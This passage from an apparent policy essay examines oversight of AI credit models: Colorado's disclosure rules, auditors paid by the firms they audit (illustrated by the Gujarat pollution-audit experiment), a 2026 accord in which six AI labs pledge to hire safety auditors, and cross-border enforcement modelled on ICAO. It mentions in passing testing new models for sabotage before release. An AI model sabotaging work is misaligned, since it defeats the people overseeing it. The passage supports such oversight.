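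Other regulators are still interested. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records could act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The same month, the campaign group Better Markets complained that guidance from the regulator of national banks fails to address what happens when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

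Colorado has chosen a duty that is easier to check. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose that they used AI, show a refused customer all the data the AI used and offer a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). An inspector can compare the data shown to the customer with the inputs in the log and find any that are missing. The customer can spot errors, such as a paid debt listed as outstanding. But she won't learn which items affected the decision, and if the model has a thousand inputs, she may not read them all.

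### Auditors paid by the audited

In New York, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate choose and pay the certifier. An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client to a less strict competitor.

The best evidence of how much this matters comes from factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues checked the results in a two-year experiment published in 2013. Auditors working in the usual way reported that 7 percent of the factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

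For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers changed four things:

1. The auditor was one that the researchers had assigned at random.
2. A central fund paid a fixed fee.
3. A second team repeated some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

In an experiment in Gujarat, randomly assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The state's pollution regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. Wright and colleagues cite the experiment as one of several showing that firms and their auditors may report false data when penalties depend on a measurement.

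Most of this would carry over to loan models. An authority could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one at random to each supplier and pay the fees from a levy on the industry. Repeat checks would cost much less than in a factory, because a second inspector would only have to rerun a hundred of the first one's cases. Companies would object that a randomly assigned auditor may not understand their system and may also work for a competitor. Both objections are fair while there are few AI auditors, and dividing the list into categories and adding confidentiality rules would only partly answer them.

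The remedy also depends on a measurement that can be repeated. The second team in Gujarat could show that an auditor's reading was false because both had measured the same particles in the same chimney. If an auditor certified that a bank's explanations were "meaningful", a second auditor would have no measurement to repeat and so could not show in the same way that the certificate was false.

### The auditors of the American accord

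Six companies are about to hire auditors before the audit criteria are settled. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed on dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

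None of these commitments specifies a standard or a test for the auditors to apply. The auditors will probably use the companies' own internal standards, which are due a month after the auditors start. If a company writes that it will test every new model for sabotage before release, an auditor can still find out whether it did. But the company can also set itself an easier requirement, and outsiders can't judge the result unless they can read both the standard and the audit. Each company also picks its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat used to.

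The accord concerns the safety of the most advanced models, so it does not help a person whose loan application a bank has refused. Its audits could still set a precedent for how outsiders examine large language models. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. A binding framework would need written criteria.

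### Enforcement across borders

The AI Act covers the loan model's supplier even if it is in another country, as long as its system is on the EU market. A provider of a high-risk system from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it who keeps the documents for the authorities. Fines can be hard to collect from a foreign company, however. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about 90 million euros in total. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that the authorities have any power over it. An authority has more leverage over the loan model's supplier because it can order the bank, which is within its reach, to stop using the system.

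Countries can also rely on each other's checks. In a mutual recognition agreement, each side accepts test results from assessors in the other's territory, so a company doesn't have to pay for the same test twice. The tests usually check compliance with the importing side's rules. The AI Act allows assessors from outside the EU to act as notified bodies if their country has such an agreement with the EU. Mutual recognition requires a test that gives the same result in both places, as a reversal test could.

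Trade agreements can limit what an inspector may ask for. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of letting software be sold, except for a specific investigation or inspection. A regulator could therefore examine the code of one lender's model, but a rule that every foreign supplier must hand over its code in advance would probably break the agreement. It is unclear whether a model's trained parameters count as source code, though this doesn't matter for a standard that requires only the ability to run the model.

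Civil aviation has gone further, because the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits governments. ICAO sets minimum safety standards for its member states. Since 1999 it has checked whether each state has the laws, inspectors and procedures to apply them, and it publishes the results. ICAO can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft, but its findings have force because states can refuse to accept each other's licences if these fall short of the minimum standards. When an ICAO audit in 2015 found serious gaps in Thailand's supervision of its airlines, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States later downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand created a new regulator and began to recertify its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

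UN Secretary-General António Guterres has named aviation as a model. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and credible ways to evaluate powerful systems (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, and he called for common methods to evaluate and verify AI risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

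This calls for criteria but supplies none. The comparison with aviation has limits. A country can refuse to let an aircraft land, but its residents can use a foreign AI model over the internet. Airlines and governments also agree on what a crash is, and investigators can usually establish the cause.

However, ICAO's auditors examine a state's ability to supervise and leave the inspection of individual aircraft to the state. An AI regime could likewise begin by auditing national authorities, as the Comptroller audited New York's. Its auditors would ask whether an authority employs anyone who can rerun a credit model, how many lenders it checked last year and how it handles complaints. States could agree on those questions long before they agree on how to judge an explanation.
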